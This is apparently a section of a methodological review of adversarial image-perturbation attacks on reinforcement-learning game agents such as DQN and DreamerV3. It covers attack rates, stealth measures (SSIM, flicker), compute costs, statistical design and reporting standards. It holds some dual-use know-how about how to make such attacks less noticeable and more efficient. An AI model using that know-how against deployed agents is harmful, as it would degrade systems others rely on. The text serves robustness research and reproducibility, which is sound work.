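A plot of return against attack rate shows how few steps an attacker needs, but only if every perturbation has the same size limit. Otherwise an attacker can attack less often by making each perturbation larger.

The rate also depends on the length of the episode, which the attack can change. Kos and Song's fixed schedule altered every tenth frame, about 125 per episode, so an episode lasted about 1,250 frames. If an attack with 120 well-timed perturbations ended the game in half that time, its rate would be about 19 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent over a full-length episode. Reporting both the number and the share of altered frames avoids this confusion. For agents with stacked inputs, researchers also need to report the share of decisions affected, because one altered image can influence four decisions.

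For attacks that steer the agent to a chosen state, the success rate is the share of attempts that end close enough to that state. As with Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack, this rate means little without the same figure for an unattacked agent. Comparing whole screens is also a crude test of closeness. In Pong, once the ball no longer overlaps its target position, being 5 pixels away adds as much to the measured difference between screens as being 50 pixels away. Success rates from few attempts are also uncertain. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent.

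### Visible difference

The budget limits the change to each pixel but doesn't show how noticeable the whole pattern is. Wang and colleagues therefore report two more measures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and pattern in the clean and altered images, and is 1 when the images are identical. Their flicker measure is the average change in the perturbation from one frame to the next, in grey levels.

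| Attack on DreamerV3 in Pong | Return | Flicker | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed pattern | 18 | 0.000 | 0.344 |
| MaxDiff | 7 | 4.357 | 0.864 |
| CIVA | 3 | 0.394 | 0.566 |

Of the three attacks, MaxDiff has the best SSIM but the worst flicker, while the fixed pattern alters the image most by SSIM but doesn't flicker at all. An attack can therefore look stealthy or obvious depending on which measure the researchers emphasise.

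SSIM also reacts strongly to the flat backgrounds of Atari screens. With the usual settings for 8-bit images, and if the perturbation leaves a patch's average brightness unchanged, the index for that patch is

(2 · covariance + 58.5) / (clean variance + altered variance + 58.5)

A perturbation with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels gives an SSIM of 0.37 on a flat patch, but 0.98 on a patch whose own standard deviation is 50, provided the perturbation is uncorrelated with the patch. This may partly explain why CIVA had an SSIM of 0.566 in Pong but 0.970 in Crafter, a survival game. Neither measure replaces a test with people watching the game at normal speed.

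### Computing time

Published times usually cover the calculation of one perturbation, which leaves out preparation and depends on the hardware. Before play, Wang and colleagues run eight-step PGD on 600 frames, which takes 4,800 gradients. From the results they extract 32 patterns that account for most of the perturbations. During play, the attack chooses only how much of each pattern to add, and smooths those amounts from frame to frame:

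new amounts = 0.75 · previous amounts + 0.25 · best amounts for this frame

They say this is about ten times faster per frame than PGD on all 12,288 input values because it adjusts only 32 numbers. But their procedure still computes the gradient for every pixel at each of its eight steps and then converts it to the 32 patterns. Adjusting fewer values doesn't remove that work, so the speedup must come from something else, such as a different number of steps. Such claims would be easier to check if papers reported the number of gradient computations as well as the time in milliseconds.

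Time can even affect which attack researchers report. Guo and colleagues let a language model propose attack settings, starting with ones that had worked on similar tasks, and rank them by a combined score:

U = D + 0.25 · F − 0.15 · log(1 + T) − 0.05 · V

F is the flip rate, T is the running time and V is the variation between episodes. In UpNDown, the attack with the highest U caused a drop of 0.709, although a slower attack caused a drop of 0.890. Choosing by U makes sense when computing time is limited, but the result understates the worst damage found, and a faster computer could change the ranking.

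### Episodes and trained agents

Extra episodes can't replace extra trained agents, and the size of the difference can be calculated. For A agents with E episodes each, the standard error of the overall average is

√( σ²ₐ/A + σ²ₑ/(A·E) )

where σₐ is the standard deviation between agents' true averages and σₑ is the standard deviation between episodes of one agent. Suppose these are 20 and 30 points:

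| Trained agents | Episodes per agent | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 22.1 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 20.4 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 7.0 |

Testing one agent for 1,000 episodes instead of 10 hardly improves the estimate for a training method, because agents trained with the same method differ. Testing ten agents for ten episodes each gives a much better estimate. If the question is about one particular network, such as a released one that others may use, testing that network for 1,000 episodes is the right choice.

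Papers that report several "seeds" often don't make clear whether they varied the trained agents or only the episodes. *RoAd-RL* ran 115,200 episodes, with three seeds and 40 episodes per seed at each budget, but tested only one trained agent for each combination of algorithm and task, so the seeds varied only the episodes. The library calculates each episode's seed from a fixed formula, so different attacks face the same starting conditions, and comparing them episode by episode removes some of the random variation.

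Wang and colleagues tested one trained agent per task, running one episode with each of five seeds. All six of their attacked Pong averages are whole numbers. Five differing Pong scores average to a whole number only about one time in five, so six such averages would be surprising. Either they rounded the averages or the five episodes in each test produced the same score. If the scores were the same, the five episodes provide little more information than one.

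Fixed starts can cause such repetition. Sticky actions help prevent it, but they also weaken attacks that depend on an exact sequence. Suppose the game repeats the previous action 25 per cent of the time and an attack forces two actions, each different from the one before. Both actions will take effect on time in only 56 per cent of attempts. Results from a game without sticky actions may therefore overstate how reliably such an attack works in a game that has them.

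### Noise controls and tuned settings

A random-noise control matters most at large budgets, where noise alone can do serious harm, as it did to Kos and Song's A3C agent at up to 13 grey levels. Wang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 24 grey levels, and Guo and colleagues' selected attacks used between 8 and 26, but neither study tested plain pixel noise at these levels. Guo and colleagues' "Random" baseline is not a noise control, because it runs a real attack with randomly chosen settings.

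The attack Guo and colleagues selected used 22 grey levels in RoadRunner and 8 in UpNDown, so the larger drop in RoadRunner doesn't show that the agent is more fragile there.

Tuning also favours lucky results. Suppose ten settings are equally strong, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. The setting with the best score will, on average, appear about 3 points stronger than it is. Guo and colleagues reduce this bias by running short trials first and then repeating the most promising settings with more episodes. Measuring the final score on separate episodes that were not used to choose the settings would remove the bias.

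### Comparing the 2026 results with DQN and A3C

| | RoAd-RL | WMAttack | CIVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main victims | DQN, PPO and SAC | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 |
| Tasks | LunarLander and Highway | 26 Atari games and 20 control tasks | Pong, Crafter and a walking robot |
| Budget | 0.005 to 0.05 | 8 to 26 grey levels for the selected Atari attacks | 24 grey levels |
| Runs | 120 episodes per budget | Episode counts not given | 5 episodes |
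| Main measures | Area under the curve | Drop, flip rate, combined score | Return, percentage drop, KL divergence, flicker, SSIM |

The *RoAd-RL* figures, including those for DQN, cannot be compared with the Atari results because its agents receive 8 or 25 numbers instead of pixels. Its comparisons between algorithms are also uneven, because the attacks on DQN and PPO limit the largest change to any single input, while those on continuous-action SAC agents limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. With eight inputs, changing each by 0.05 gives a length of about 0.14, so the same ε allows larger changes against DQN than against SAC.

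Guo and colleagues' drops, D, can be compared in games where scores can't be negative and the clean score is large, because D is then almost exactly the share of the score lost. In RoadRunner, DreamerV3 lost 89 per cent of its score at 22 grey levels, while a DQN agent attacked with PA-AD lost its whole score at 0.13 grey levels. This suggests that DreamerV3 is harder to attack, but the attacks also differed, and a planning attack might need a much smaller budget.

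Wang and colleagues' DreamerV3 study reports raw Pong scores in the same units as those for DQN and A3C, but under different conditions. Their agent receives a 64 × 64 colour image, and its internal state holds information from earlier images. Episodes end after 1,000 steps and the attack starts only at step 200, so the final score includes points won before the attack. The agent's 3 points at 24 grey levels are also not a reliable worst case for DreamerV3. Guo and colleagues report a drop of 1.971 in Pong at only 10 grey levels, so their agent lost heavily unless it was already playing badly.

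Comparing attacks within one study avoids many of these differences, but the results still depend on how the researchers implemented each attack. Wang and colleagues describe PA-AD as a learned policy that outputs the whole perturbation, which is how SA-RL works. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* defines PA-AD as an attack with a separate director and actor. The 17 points that DreamerV3 kept under Wang and colleagues' version are therefore weak evidence about PA-AD. Their printed procedure for MaxDiff also starts from the clean image, where the gradient is normally zero. The attack still cut the score to 7, so another group would have to guess whether the program used a different start or randomness in the agent's internal state made the gradient nonzero.

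### What a report must state

For another group to repeat an experiment, the report must give at least:

- **The victims:** the training algorithm, network and number of training steps; how many agents the researchers trained and how they chose the ones to attack; and whether the agents sample actions or take the most probable one.
- **The game:** its version, available actions, frame repeat, starting conditions, sticky-action probability and episode limit.
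- **The input:** image size, colour, stacking, pixel scale and rounding, and whether the attacker can alter stored images.
- **The attack:** its loss, including any softmax temperature; its starting point, number of steps, step size and restarts; the norm and the budget in grey levels; and how the researchers chose these settings.
- **The timing:** when the attack begins, how many images it alters and how many decisions it affects.
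- **The scores:** raw returns without an attack, under attack and under random noise of the same size, at several budgets, with the number of episodes and the variation between trained agents.
- **The cost:** the hardware, preparation time and time per perturbation.
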